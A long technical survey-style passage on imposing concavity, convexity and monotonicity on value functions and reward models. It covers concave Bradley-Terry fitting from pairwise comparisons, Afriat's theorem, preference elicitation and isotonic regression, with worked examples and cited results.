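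*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) points out that the best policy can depend on whether one applies a non-linear utility to each step's rewards or to their total. With a weighted sum of the scores, the best policy is the same either way. For example, if a policy alternates between responses with scores (10, 0) and (0, 10), each response earns 3.16 under √*t* + √*b*, but the average scores (5, 5) would earn 4.47. Developers who want every response to be balanced must apply the concave function to each response separately.

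*CC-AOS* (Yu, 2026) used a similar result for systems that classify a signal and incur a penalty λ for each further observation. Any stopping rule has a total loss equal to its expected error plus λ times its expected number of observations, which is a straight line in λ. The optimal loss is the minimum of these lines, so it is concave in λ, never falls as λ rises, and has a slope no greater than the number of observations still available.

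Yu built these properties into a network and compared it, on simulated data, with a network of the same size that lacked them. The unconstrained network made impossible predictions, violating monotonicity in 7.10% of the checks and concavity of the value in 1.69%, while the constrained network never violated either. But the constrained network's decisions were slightly worse, with an average cost of 0.059501 compared with 0.059223 for the unconstrained one.

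### Beliefs about hidden states

If a decision-maker cannot observe the true state but assigns a probability to each possible state, the optimal value is convex in those probabilities. A complete plan specifies an action now and an action after every possible sequence of observations. Its value is the probability-weighted average of its expected rewards from each state, so it is linear in the probabilities. If there are finitely many states, actions, observations and steps, there are finitely many plans. The optimal value is then the maximum of finitely many linear functions, which is convex.

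A standard test problem has an agent facing two doors, with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the tiger's door costs 100, opening the other earns 10, and listening for the tiger costs 1. Let *b* be the probability that the tiger is behind the left door. With one action left, the best value is

$$\max(10 - 110b,\; -1,\; 110b - 100)$$

where the three terms are the values of opening the left door, listening, and opening the right door. Listening is best when *b* is between 0.1 and 0.9. The value is 10 when the agent is certain and −1 when the odds are even.

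Calculating the value exactly soon becomes impractical. With three actions and two possible sounds, there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and over 14 million for four, although most are never the best. Researchers therefore approximate the value with neural networks, which need not be convex.

In *Convex Is Back*, Koutas, Hettegger and colleagues (2025) tested whether enforcing convexity helps. They either penalized violations of convexity or used a network that is convex by construction, and they tried 200 training settings for each method. When the agent's hearing was perfect during training, 193 of the unconstrained runs found the optimal policy, compared with 178 of the runs with a slope-based penalty and 68 of the runs with built-in convexity. They suspect that correcting the network's weights after every update interfered with learning.

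Koutas and colleagues tested the runs that had found the optimal policy with less reliable hearing than in training. Among agents trained with perfect hearing, the convex ones generally did better than the unconstrained ones. These agents had encountered only even odds and certainty during training, and convexity limits the values in between. For agents trained with imperfect hearing, the constraint made no noticeable difference. In a larger problem, where an agent on a grid has to work out which rocks are good, agents trained with the slope-based penalty earned a higher average reward than unconstrained ones, both in the training conditions and in new ones.

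### Resources to allocate

The value of a linear allocation problem is concave in the available resources. Suppose a farmer has *b* kilograms of fertiliser and two fields. The better field earns $3 per kilogram for up to 4 kilograms, and the poorer field earns $1 for each kilogram beyond that. The farmer's highest possible income is min(3*b*, 8 + *b*). Returns diminish because the farmer fertilises the better field first.

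The general proof mixes two plans. The farmer can earn $6 with 2 kilograms and $16 with 8. Carrying out half of each plan uses 5 kilograms and earns $11, so the best plan for 5 kilograms must earn at least $11, and in fact it earns $13. The proof requires resources that can be divided. If the fertiliser came in sealed 2-kilogram bags, the income from 0, 1 and 2 kilograms would be $0, $0 and $6, which is not concave.

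*Learning Optimal Power Flow Value Functions with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (Rosemberg, Tanneau and colleagues, 2023) describes the corresponding minimization case, in which the lowest cost of a linear problem is convex in the requirements. Solving the problem once gives both the value and the slope at that point. The farmer's earnings rise by $3 per kilogram at 2 kilograms and by $1 per kilogram at 8. Given these slopes and the earnings at both points, concavity means that 5 kilograms must earn between $11 and $13. Two solved cases therefore limit the answer for every case between them. A person's judgment of a response gives no slope and contains noise, so it constrains a fitted reward much less.

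Rosemberg and colleagues trained networks to predict the lowest cost of meeting electricity demand on four grids, the largest with 6,468 connection points. For each grid, they computed this cost for 50,000 demand patterns and trained on 40% of them. They compared an input-convex network with an unrestricted one of the same design.

In the linear version of the problem, where the value is provably convex, the convex network had a lower average error on all four grids, at 0.15–0.28% compared with 0.19–0.38%. But its worst error was higher on three grids, including the largest, where it was 1.76% compared with 1.15%. The worst errors matter more when another program searches the predictions for the best option. The convex network's average error was also at least as low on the full alternating-current problem, whose value may not be convex, so a good convex fit is weak evidence that the underlying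 function is convex.

Fusco, Lodi and Marla (2026), in *Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees*, also optimised against the predictions. In their problem, an operator decides which generators to switch on before demand is known, then runs them as cheaply as possible. The expected running cost is convex in the first decision if the later decisions are continuous, but usually not if the operator can also switch on extra generators later.

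On a grid with 30 connection points, the convex network predicted costs less accurately than an unrestricted one, with a median error of 6.0% against 4.7%. But the schedules chosen with it cost 0.9–4.1% more than the best possible, compared with 8.6–13.6% for the unrestricted network. An unrestricted network can contain false low-cost regions that lead the optimiser to poor schedules, which is one reason for using a convex network and would fit this result. On a grid with 14 connection points, however, the convex network's schedules were worse, costing 0.25–0.77% more than the optimum, compared with 0.07–0.14% for the unrestricted network.

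The schedules in this test consist of on/off decisions. As with yes/no scores, some convex function can match any set of costs, so convexity alone cannot explain the better schedules. The explanation must involve the particular networks and how they were trained. Fusco and colleagues also added a correction step that calculated the exact cost of the chosen schedule, used it to add a lower bound on the cost, and optimised again. This reached the optimum in every test case, usually within 13 rounds, and the guarantee did not depend on the network's accuracy.

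### States that change over time

A concave reward does not guarantee that the value is concave in the current state. Suppose the reward is the state *s*, the next state is *s*², and there are no actions. The reward is linear and therefore concave, but the next step contributes *s*², which is convex. Over two steps without discounting, the value is *s* + *s*². It is 0 at *s* = 0, 0.75 at *s* = 0.5 and 2 at *s* = 1. A concave function would be at least 1, the average of the two end values, at the midpoint.

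Choosing the best action can also destroy concavity. Suppose the reward is *a* × *s*, where *s* is the state and the action *a* ranges from −1 to 1. The reward is linear in the state for any fixed action, and linear in the action for any fixed state. But the best action is 1 when *s* is positive and −1 when *s* is negative, so the best reward is |*s*|, which is convex but not concave.

These examples show what a concavity proof has to rule out. Write *s*′ for the next state and γ for the discount factor. The best value at time *t* is

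$$V_t(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s')] \right\}$$

If the final value is concave, concavity carries back to every earlier step when three conditions hold:

- The reward is concave in the state and action together.
- Any mixture of two allowed state-action pairs is also allowed.
- The expected next value is concave in the state and action together.

The last condition holds for linear dynamics, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action, plus noise that does not depend on either. It also holds for non-linear dynamics if the next state is a concave function of the state and action and the next value never falls as the state rises. This follows from the concave counterpart of the composition rule that Amos and colleagues use for convex networks. For instance, with reward *s* and next state √*s*, the two-step value is *s* + √*s*, which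 is concave.

When a language model is partway through a response, the state is the text so far. Two texts cannot be averaged, so these conditions give no reason to expect the value to be concave in the state, even if the final reward is concave in the criterion scores.

Convex value functions are a better fit for industrial control. Many controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out the first action and then plan again. *Learning a convex cost-to-go for single step model predictive control* (Turan, Mdoe and Jäschke, 2023) replaces the steps after the first with a learned estimate of the remaining cost. The true remaining cost is convex if the dynamics are linear and the costs and constraint sets are convex.

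Turan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence in this section that convexity reduces the amount of training data needed. They simulated a chemical reactor with four state variables, solved the control problem from 625 starting points, and trained networks on random subsets of the solutions. The convex network chose fairly good actions after only 50 examples, and its results varied much less between training runs than an ordinary network's. The ordinary network also chose good actions by 400 examples. Convexity could reduce the data needed severalfold, but the test used the same 625 starting points that supplied the training data. The solutions also had almost no noise, whereas human judgments would be much noisier.

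They also noticed that a cost fitted with planes can be flat at its minimum, so many actions look equally good and the controller may behave poorly near its target. They avoided this by adding a curved term that is provably never greater than the true cost. A concave reward made of a few planes could also have a flat top, where a policy would get no guidance.

Convexity is easier to establish than concavity when the decision-maker is maximising, because the maximum of several convex functions is always convex. It is therefore enough to check that the value of each action is convex. Lemaire, Pagès and Yeo (2024), in *A new Input Convex Neural Network with application to options pricing*, apply this to financial options, which give their holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. An option's value is convex in current prices if its payoff is convex and if averaging any convex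 function over the next prices gives a convex function of current prices. The usual model of share prices meets the second condition because it multiplies each price by a random factor that doesn't depend on the price.

Hannah and Dunson tested CAP on an option to buy the average of several shares at any time before a deadline. They simulated price paths and worked backwards from the deadline. At each date, they fitted the value of waiting as a function of current prices. The rule was to exercise the option if doing so paid at least the fitted value. The table gives the average income, in discounted dollars, from following each fitted rule on new price paths. Ridge regression uses the same polynomial as least squares but penalises large coefficients.

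| Method and number of training paths | 1 share | 10 shares | 30 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast CAP, 10,000 | 27.67 | 19.12 | 17.30 |
| Ridge regression, 10,000 | 27.47 | 18.94 | 16.63 |
| Least-squares polynomial, 10,000 | 27.55 | 17.51 | 7.31 |
| Least-squares polynomial, 50,000 | 26.71 | 19.59 | 15.57 |
| Approximate upper bound | 30.21 | 21.08 | 19.74 |

With 30 shares, the polynomial has roughly 500 terms and overfits badly. Fast CAP and ridge regression both earned more from 10,000 paths than the least-squares polynomial did from 50,000. Ridge regression does not impose convexity, so most of the reduction in data needed in this test came from preventing overfitting, which a simple penalty can also do. Fast CAP earned about 1% more than ridge regression with one or ten shares and 4% more with thirty. With thirty shares, it also took under 6 minutes, compared with 97 for ridge regression,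 and it did not require choosing the polynomial's terms.

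## Learning a concave reward from a small number of comparisons

In the control and pricing problems, a simulator or solver supplied the values to fit. Judges usually say only which of two responses is better, so fitting a concave reward function requires estimating the rewards and the function's shape at the same time.

### The concave Bradley-Terry fit

Suppose response *i* has a list of criterion scores *x*ᵢ, and judges preferred response *i* to response *j* a total of *c*ᵢⱼ times. Give each response an unknown reward *r*ᵢ and an unknown slope vector *g*ᵢ, and solve

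$$\min \sum_{i \ne j} c_{ij} \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_j \le r_i + g_i^{\top}(x_j - x_i) \ \text{ for all } i \ne j$$

The fit minimizes the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty. Its constraints are those of the least-squares convex fit with the inequality reversed, so the plane at each response must pass at or above the rewards of all the others. The predicted reward of a new response is the height of the lowest plane at that point.

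This problem is convex. The function log(1 + *e*^(−*u*)) is convex in *u*, and *u* is the difference between two unknowns, so the objective is convex. The criterion scores are known, so every constraint is linear in the unknowns. A standard solver can therefore find the best fit without getting stuck at a worse local optimum. Only differences between rewards matter, so the user also has to choose a zero point. *Machine Learning Model for Sparse PCM Completion* (2026) describes the usual choice, which is to make the rewards sum to zero.

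However, the problem may have no solution if some concave reward gives the winner of every comparison a higher value than the loser. Doubling all the rewards and slopes then still satisfies the constraints and lowers the penalty. This can be repeated indefinitely, so the rewards grow without limit. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) gives the condition that prevents this in the ordinary fit: for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. Small datasets often fail this condition, because a single response that won all its comparisons violates it.

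The remedy is to limit the slopes or the rewards. A Gaussian prior is a softer version that penalizes large rewards. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) proves that this prior guarantees a unique solution for the ordinary fit and bounds how much a single new comparison can change the scores. The concave fit also has a unique solution, because the set of rewards that satisfy the constraints is convex.

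When judges answer with perfect consistency, the slope limit determines the size of the reward. If they always prefer level 1 of some attribute to level 0, a limit of 3 gives a reward gap of 3 and a limit of 6 gives a gap of 6, and their answers don't show which limit is right. During training, doubling the gap has the same effect as halving the KL penalty β.

Concavity itself sometimes keeps the rewards finite. Suppose judges compare three equally spaced levels and always prefer the lowest and the highest to the middle one. A concave reward cannot put the middle level below the average of the other two, and the best fit gives all three the same reward. Its penalty is 0.69 per comparison, the same as for random guessing, even though the judges never disagreed. A high penalty on consistent answers is a sign that concavity is the wrong assumption.

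### A worked example with four levels

Suppose an attribute has four equally spaced levels, numbered 0 to 3. Judges prefer level 1 to level 0 in 75% of a large number of trials, level 2 to level 1 in 6 of 10, and level 3 to level 2 in 4 of 5. Without a shape constraint, the estimated increase in reward from one level to the next is the logarithm of the ratio of the higher level's wins to its losses.

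| Comparison | Wins | Unconstrained step | Concave step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 0 | 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 over 1 | 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 3 over 2 | 4 of 5 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

The unconstrained rewards are 0, 1.10, 1.50 and 2.89. The steps of a concave reward never grow, but here the last step is larger than the second. The best concave fit makes these two steps equal and pools their data into 10 wins in 15 comparisons, which gives a step of log 2, or 0.69. The first step stays at 1.10 because it is already larger. The concave rewards are 0, 1.10, 1.79 and 2.48.

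This is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which statisticians use to fit monotone functions. It merges neighbouring groups that are in the wrong order until no such groups remain. It works here because each comparison involves neighbouring levels, so the penalty splits into one term per step. Problems with several attributes, or with comparisons that skip levels, require the full convex programme.

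Pooling is reasonable here because five trials are weak evidence. If the true chance of preferring level 3 were two thirds, there would be a 46% chance that judges chose it at least 4 times out of 5. The observed answers to the last two comparisons are only 1.37 times as likely under the unconstrained fit as under the concave one. With 600 wins out of 1,000 and 400 out of 500, the ratio would be about 50 trillion, and concavity would clearly be false. But the concave fit would return the same rewards in both cases, so its user has to check how much the constraint increased the penalty.

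Concavity can also help fill in missing comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues show that how fast Bradley-Terry scores can be learned depends on how decisive the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect the items. If judges compared only level 0 with level 1 and level 2 with level 3, the ordinary fit could not place one pair relative to the other. If the two measured steps were 1.10 and 0.69, concavity would put the step from level 1 to level 2 between those values. It would also limit the reward of an untested level 4 to at most 0.69 above that of level 3, but would set no lower limit.

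### Why CAP cannot use comparisons directly

CAP fits a separate plane to the scores in each region, but a comparison supplies only the difference between two rewards. If both responses lie in the same region, the plane's height cancels out and the comparison gives information only about the plane's slope. If they lie in different regions, the predicted difference depends on both planes, so the two must be fitted together. Moving a boundary also changes which planes a comparison depends on.

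One solution is to estimate a score for each response from the comparisons and then run CAP on the scores. Some methods for learning reward trees begin by estimating scores this way. The approach suits a small set of responses that judges compare many times. But in a typical language-model dataset, many responses appear in only one comparison. The ordinary fit sends the score of such a response to plus or minus infinity. A penalty can keep the score finite, but the score then depends heavily on the penalty's strength.

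The alternative is to fit a few planes by repeating two steps. The first step keeps each response assigned to one plane, which makes each reward linear in the coefficients, and fits all the planes together by logistic regression on the comparisons. The second step reassigns each response to whichever plane is lowest there. This resembles Magnani and Boyd's procedure and, like it, may cycle or stop at a poor fit. Each reward is a minimum over the planes, so the difference between two rewards is generally neither convex nor concave in the coefficients. The full programme avoids this by giving every response its own plane, but it has many more unknowns.

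### What comparisons reveal about curvature

If judges never make errors, comparisons reveal only a ranking. A ranking rules out a convex preference if some response is a mixture of responses that all rank strictly above it. Any finite ranking without ties that is consistent with a convex preference also fits some concave reward, so such a ranking can't rule out a concave reward without also ruling out a convex preference.

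We can construct a concave reward that fits the ranking by listing the responses from best to worst and making each drop in reward far larger than the last, for instance 0, −1, −100 and −10,000. Concavity would fail only if some response were a weighted average of others and had a lower reward than the same weighted average of their rewards. Any such average must include a response worse than the one it reproduces, and if the drops are large enough, that worse response pulls the average reward below the reward of the response being reproduced.

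Some conclusions about curvature from choice frequencies do not depend on the logistic formula. If the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in reward, equal win rates imply equal gaps. In the four-level example, concavity requires that the win rates never rise from one step to the next under any formula in which a larger gap means a higher win rate. The pooled win rate is two thirds under every such formula. The Thurstone-Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic curve with the normal one, gives rewards of 0, 0.67, 1.11 and 1.54. These differ from the Bradley-Terry rewards, but the last two steps are still equal, apart from rounding.

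Yamasaki also learns the curve from the data. The method alternates between improving the scores and refitting the curve with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The training error never rises, but finding the scores is generally no longer a convex problem after the first round. A concave fit that also learned the curve would therefore lose the guarantee of finding the best solution. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives one argument for using the logistic curve by default. Among models that match the items' average results, the logistic model makes the outcomes as unpredictable as possible, so it adds the least extra structure.

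No choice of curve helps if some comparisons are harder to judge than others at the same difference in reward. Suppose the true steps between four levels are all 1, but the better responses are more technical, so judges' errors are 1.5 times as large on the second comparison as on the first, and twice as large on the third. The win rates fall from 73% to 66% to 62%. A Bradley-Terry fit would turn these into steps of 1, 0.67 and 0.5, so the fitted reward would look concave even though the true reward is linear.

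The way developers collect comparisons can also create curvature that doesn't reflect what people value. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if winning and losing responses come from two independent sources, the choice probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the winning source to its probability under the losing source. This could happen if a developer always labels a strong model's responses as better than a weak model's. If a criterion score is normally distributed in both sources, the learned reward is concave when the strong model's scores vary less than the weak model's, and convex when they vary more.

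When judges differ, the fitted reward can also rank options differently from their average value. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) discusses whether an assistant should tell students about Pell grants, which are US grants for students with financial need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information is worth 10 to the 20% of students who qualify and −1 to the rest, who waste time reading it. Its average value is 1.2, but it wins only 20% of comparisons against leaving it out, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts the reward for including it 1.39 below the reward for leaving it out.

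### Purchases and Afriat's theorem

Afriat's theorem lets economists assume concavity when they study purchases, and it also shows how to construct a concave utility from a record of purchases. Let *p*ᵢ be the prices at purchase *i* and *x*ᵢ the basket bought. If another basket *x*ⱼ would have cost no more at prices *p*ᵢ, the shopper has revealed a preference for *x*ᵢ over *x*ⱼ. The record is consistent if, whenever a chain of these preferences leads from *x*ᵢ to *x*ⱼ, *x*ᵢ would have cost at least as much as *x*ⱼ at prices *p*ⱼ. Economists call this condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference.

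The theorem shows that three statements are equivalent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that the theorem covers any non-satiated utility, meaning one under which some slightly different basket is always better.

- Some non-satiated utility function explains the purchases.
- The purchases satisfy the axiom.
- There are numbers *U*ᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ that satisfy

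$$U_j \le U_i + \lambda_i\, p_i^{\top}(x_j - x_i) \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

These numbers define a utility that is the minimum of the planes *U*ᵢ + λᵢ*p*ᵢ·(*x* − *x*ᵢ), so it is concave and rises with every good that has a positive price. The inequalities are the constraints of the concave Bradley-Terry fit with *g*ᵢ = λᵢ*p*ᵢ. Prices give the direction of each slope *g*ᵢ and leave only its length unknown, whereas with comparisons both are unknown.

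For example, a shopper with utility *x*² + *y*² dislikes mixtures and spends the whole budget on whichever good is cheaper. A shopper with utility *x* + *y* does the same whenever the prices differ. Purchases at unequal prices therefore cannot distinguish the convex utility from the linear one, which is also concave. Asking each shopper to compare 10 units of one good with 5 of each does distinguish them, because the first shopper prefers the 10 units and the second is indifferent.

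Assuming concavity doesn't rule out any consistent purchase record, so it doesn't make learning from purchases easier. Zadimoghaddam (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, notes that learning from all increasing concave utilities is as hard as learning from all utilities, and that no finite number of purchases guarantees accurate predictions in general. Learning therefore requires more structure, and *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) reports that utilities with bounded slopes can be learned efficiently. Non-linear budgets, it adds, require more sophisticated algorithms, which guarantee only approximate consistency with the record. With pairwise comparisons, however, concavity does exclude some possible answers, so it can reduce the amount of feedback needed.

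*Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) describes PEARL, an algorithm that uses the theorem to fit a utility function of a chosen form to a record of purchases. The most flexible form is a neural network kept concave and increasing in the quantities bought by the same kind of weight restrictions that Amos and colleagues use in their convex networks. PEARL first checks the record against the axiom and shrinks the baskets slightly if they violate it. Then, for each purchase, it looks for the cheapest basket that gives at least as much utility as the one bought, according to the current network. If the shopper could have got the same utility for less, the network must be wrong, so training adjusts it to close the gap between the two costs.

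In the tests, simulated shoppers chose baskets according to the Cobb-Douglas utility, a standard concave formula. The table compares the typical error in the predicted quantities for new purchases with the errors of the best of seven standard prediction methods and of PEARL with the Cobb-Douglas formula built in.

| Simulated purchases | Concave network | Best standard method | Formula built in |
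|---|---|---|---|
| 2 goods, 160 purchases, no noise | 0.009 | 1.984 | 0.002 |
| 10 goods, 1,600 purchases, no noise | 0.052 | 0.299 | 0.027 |
| 2 goods, 160 purchases, random noise | 0.238 | 1.857 | 1.679 |
| 2 goods, 160 purchases, prices linked to tastes | 2.197 | 3.234 | 2.018 |
| 5 goods, 1,600 purchases, prices linked to tastes | 3.065 | 3.846 | 4.530 |

The network did very well on clean data, but the test suited its design. Its best version takes logarithms of the inputs, and the logarithm of a Cobb-Douglas utility is a weighted sum of logarithms, so the network could almost reproduce the true formula. With two other concave designs, the error in the first test was 0.197 and 0.340, still well below 1.984. When Grześkiewicz removed the concavity restrictions, the error rose to between 15 and 24. This increase does not measure how much data concavity saves, because PEARL's search for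 the cheapest basket relies on concavity. When prices were linked to tastes, the advantage over the best standard method shrank to 20–32%.

### Choosing without knowing the exact reward

With few answers, many concave functions fit equally well. Preference robust optimisation keeps all of them. It forms the set 𝒰 of utilities that agree with the answers and the assumed shape, then chooses the option *z* whose expected utility is highest in the worst case:

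$$\max_{z} \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}[u(z)]$$

*Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) credits Armbruster and Delage with showing that the basic problem reduces to a linear programme when the gambles in the questions have finitely many outcomes.

The questions usually involve gambles because choices between gambles reveal curvature even when the answers contain no errors. If a person maximises expected utility and prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 0 or 10, their utility at 5 must be above the average of their utilities at 0 and 10. However, this method measures attitudes to risk, which may differ from how much someone values each extra unit of quality.

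Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, choose each question to shrink the set of possible utility functions as much as they can. They assume that the utility *u* is increasing and concave, that its slope is at most *L*, and that *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1. The method finds the outcome where the possible utilities differ most. It then offers a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble that pays 1 or 0, with the chance of winning 1 set to the midpoint of the possible utilities at that outcome. Either answer halves the range of possible utilities there.

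Suppose *L* is 4. Concavity requires *u*(0.25) to be at least 0.25, and the slope limit allows it to be as high as 1. This is the widest range of possible utilities on the curve. The person then chooses between a sure 0.25 and a 62.5% chance of 1. If they choose the sure amount, *u*(0.25) must be between 0.625 and 1. After three sure choices in a row, the range is at most 0.094 wide at every point on the curve.

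If a person takes the gamble all three times, the remaining range is 0.43, because halving the range at one point may leave it wide elsewhere. Chen and colleagues prove that the set of possible utilities eventually shrinks to the true utility under moderate conditions. In their simulations, it shrank much faster than with the older method of picking the sure amount at random.

The worst-case rule can make poor choices while the set of possible utilities is large. Suppose the options, before any questions are asked, are a sure 0.3 or a 45% chance of 1. The gamble is worth 0.45 under every utility in the set, while the sure amount could be worth as little as 0.3, so the rule chooses the gamble, even though most utilities in the set may rank the sure amount higher. If the person then chooses the sure 0.25 in the first question, the value of 0.3 must be at least 0.65, and the rule switches to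 the sure 0.3.

*A Robo-Advisor System* (Chen and Liu, 2024) also computes optimistic and neutral utilities from the same set and uses them to recommend investments. For a reward model, the worst-case reward is a concave function of the response, because the minimum of any number of concave functions is concave. But the user must first fix the reward's zero and scale, or the worst case could be arbitrarily low.

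With two or more attributes, risk aversion and concavity are separate properties, and neither implies the other. In *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call people risk-averse if they prefer an even chance of (low, high) or (high, low) to an even chance of (low, low) or (high, high). The reward √(*t* × *b*) is concave, but with levels of 0 and 4 it averages 0 on the first gamble and 2 on the second, so it favors the riskier one. Wu and colleagues also give a risk-averse utility that is not concave. A person's choice between such gambles therefore doesn't show whether their reward is concave.

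### How many questions are enough

Few questions are enough for a weighted sum of criteria, if every answer is right. The polyhedral method, which market researchers developed, represents each possible set of weights as a point and all the sets still consistent with the answers as a region with flat sides. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, describe how it chooses each question:

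1. Find the centre of the region and its longest axis.
2. Take the two points where this axis meets the boundary. They represent two very different sets of weights.
3. Find the product that is best under each set of weights, subject to a common limit on the product's value at the centre.
4. Ask which of the two products the person prefers, and discard the part of the region that disagrees with the answer.

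*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) applies a similar method to reward functions for reinforcement learning. Learning *n* weights takes on the order of *n* log κ questions, where κ is *n* times the size of the initial region divided by the allowed error. With an initial size of 1 and an allowed error of 0.01, this is about 70 questions for 10 weights and 800 for 89, ignoring constants.

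The guarantee depends on being able to construct any comparison the method requires. Shi and Knox invent pairs of hypothetical outcomes, but for a language model, someone would have to write two responses whose criterion scores differ exactly as specified. The numbers also apply only to a weighted sum, and a concave reward with bends has more unknowns.

Zhang and colleagues adapt the polyhedral method to a curved utility of one attribute, adding new bend points as the questions proceed. They assume only that the utility never decreases, because they argue that reliable information about shape is often unavailable. *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions* (Haskell, Huang and Xu, 2018) instead weakens concavity to quasi-concavity. When the true utility was concave, the method of Chen and colleagues, which assumes concavity, narrowed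 the set of possible utilities faster than an earlier polyhedral method. A correct shape assumption therefore seems to save questions, though this evidence comes from simulated answers.

Human errors increase the number of questions considerably. A method that discards every utility that disagrees with an answer can discard the true one after a single mistake. If a judge is right 75% of the time, ten answers are all correct only 5.6% of the time. Raising that to 95% by majority vote would require asking each question 23 times, for 230 answers in total. The real number could be higher, because questions at the midpoint tend to offer options of nearly equal value, which people judge least reliably.

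Some methods allow for mistaken answers. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes error-free answers, but it describes a version by Bertsimas and O'Hair that lets a limited number of past answers be wrong. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) uses a similar allowance with online workers, who compared policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients. A larger allowance makes the method less likely to discard the true utility, but each answer then rules out fewer alternatives. The concave Bradley-Terry fit never discards a reward function outright, because an answer that is unlikely under a function only raises that function's penalty.

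## Monotone rewards built from named criteria

Monotonicity is easier to justify than concavity because a developer doesn't have to know whether the reward for a criterion levels off. But learning a reward function with only a monotonicity constraint takes a lot of data, and with many criteria it requires a further assumption, usually that the reward is a weighted sum of the criterion scores.

### Isotonic regression with several criteria

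Isotonic regression finds the monotone function closest to the data in squared error. For responses with criterion scores *x*ᵢ and ratings *y*ᵢ, it finds the fitted values *ŷ*ᵢ that solve

$$\min \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat y_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat y_i \ge \hat y_j \ \text{ whenever } x_i \ge x_j$$

Here *x*ᵢ ≥ *x*ⱼ means that response *i* scores at least as high as response *j* on every criterion. With one criterion, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm solves the problem. With several, it is a quadratic programme like the least-squares convex fit, but without slopes. A developer who has comparisons instead of ratings could minimise the Bradley-Terry penalty under the same constraints, and the problem would still be convex.

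Suppose judges grade accuracy and clarity from 0 to 2. Four responses with grades (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) receive overall ratings of 2, 5, 3 and 4. The response at (2, 2) is at least as good as the one at (2, 0) on both criteria but has a lower rating, so the fit gives both of them the average, 4.5, and leaves the other two ratings unchanged. A new response at (1, 1) must then get a reward between 2 and 4.5, but monotonicity doesn't determine where in that range.

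Learning is slow because most pairs of responses do not constrain each other, since each is better on some criterion. Han, Wang and colleagues (2017) prove in *Isotonic regression in general dimensions* that with *d* ≥ 2 criteria the best possible worst-case error shrinks like *n*^(−1/*d*), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes 4 times the data with two criteria and about 1,000 times with ten. For convex functions with bounded slopes, it takes 2.8 times the data with two criteria and 11 times with ten, although the slope limit accounts for part of that advantage. Isotonic regression learns faster if the true function is constant on each of a few boxes, but halving the error with ten criteria still takes 32 times the data.

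Learning is easier when each criterion has only a few grades. Two criteria with five grades each have 25 combinations, and once judges have rated every combination many times, doubling the data roughly halves the error. Six criteria with five grades each have 15,625 combinations, and collecting that many ratings of each is feasible for a large website but not for a small panel of judges.

### Between isotonic and linear regression

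Kitch and Shah let the data decide how far to depart from a weighted sum. Their method looks for a monotone function *f* and a linear function *g* with non-negative weights that together minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(f(x_j) - y_j\right)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{x}\left(f(x) - g(x)\right)^2$$

The second sum runs over the *M* distinct combinations of scores in the data. When λ is zero, this is isotonic regression. A larger λ pulls *f* towards the linear function, and an infinite λ gives ordinary linear regression with non-negative weights.

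To choose λ, they fit the function to three quarters of the data with each of 20 values, keep the value with the lowest error on the remaining quarter, and refit on all the data. For a combination of scores missing from the data, the method predicts the midpoint of the range that monotonicity allows, or extends the linear function if λ is infinite. In the example above, isotonic regression would predict 3.25 for the response at (1, 1).

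Kitch and Shah prove two guarantees, both for the fit before the final refitting. If the true preference is linear, the method's worst-case error is at most a constant multiple of linear regression's, and that constant grows slowly with the number of λ values tried. If the true preference is only monotone, the error is at most on the order of *N*^(−1/*d*), up to logarithmic factors, as long as every combination of scores has some chance of occurring. Linear regression has no such guarantee in the monotone case, because its error may stop falling as *N* grows.

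### Preferences that additive models miss

A common way to relax a weighted sum is to use an additive model, which transforms each criterion separately, adds the results and may then transform the total. It can represent diminishing returns in a criterion, or a cut-off like the ones some people use when deciding who should receive a kidney. A model with interactions may also include products of the transformed criteria.

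Kitch and Shah prove that even additive models with interactions cannot represent every monotone preference. Their counterexample is a grid of rewards for two criteria with four levels each. One corner of the grid, shown here in twelfths, is enough to rule out models without interactions.

| | Second criterion = 1 | Second criterion = 2 | Second criterion = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First criterion = 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
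| First criterion = 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| First criterion = 3 | 4 | 8 | 11 |

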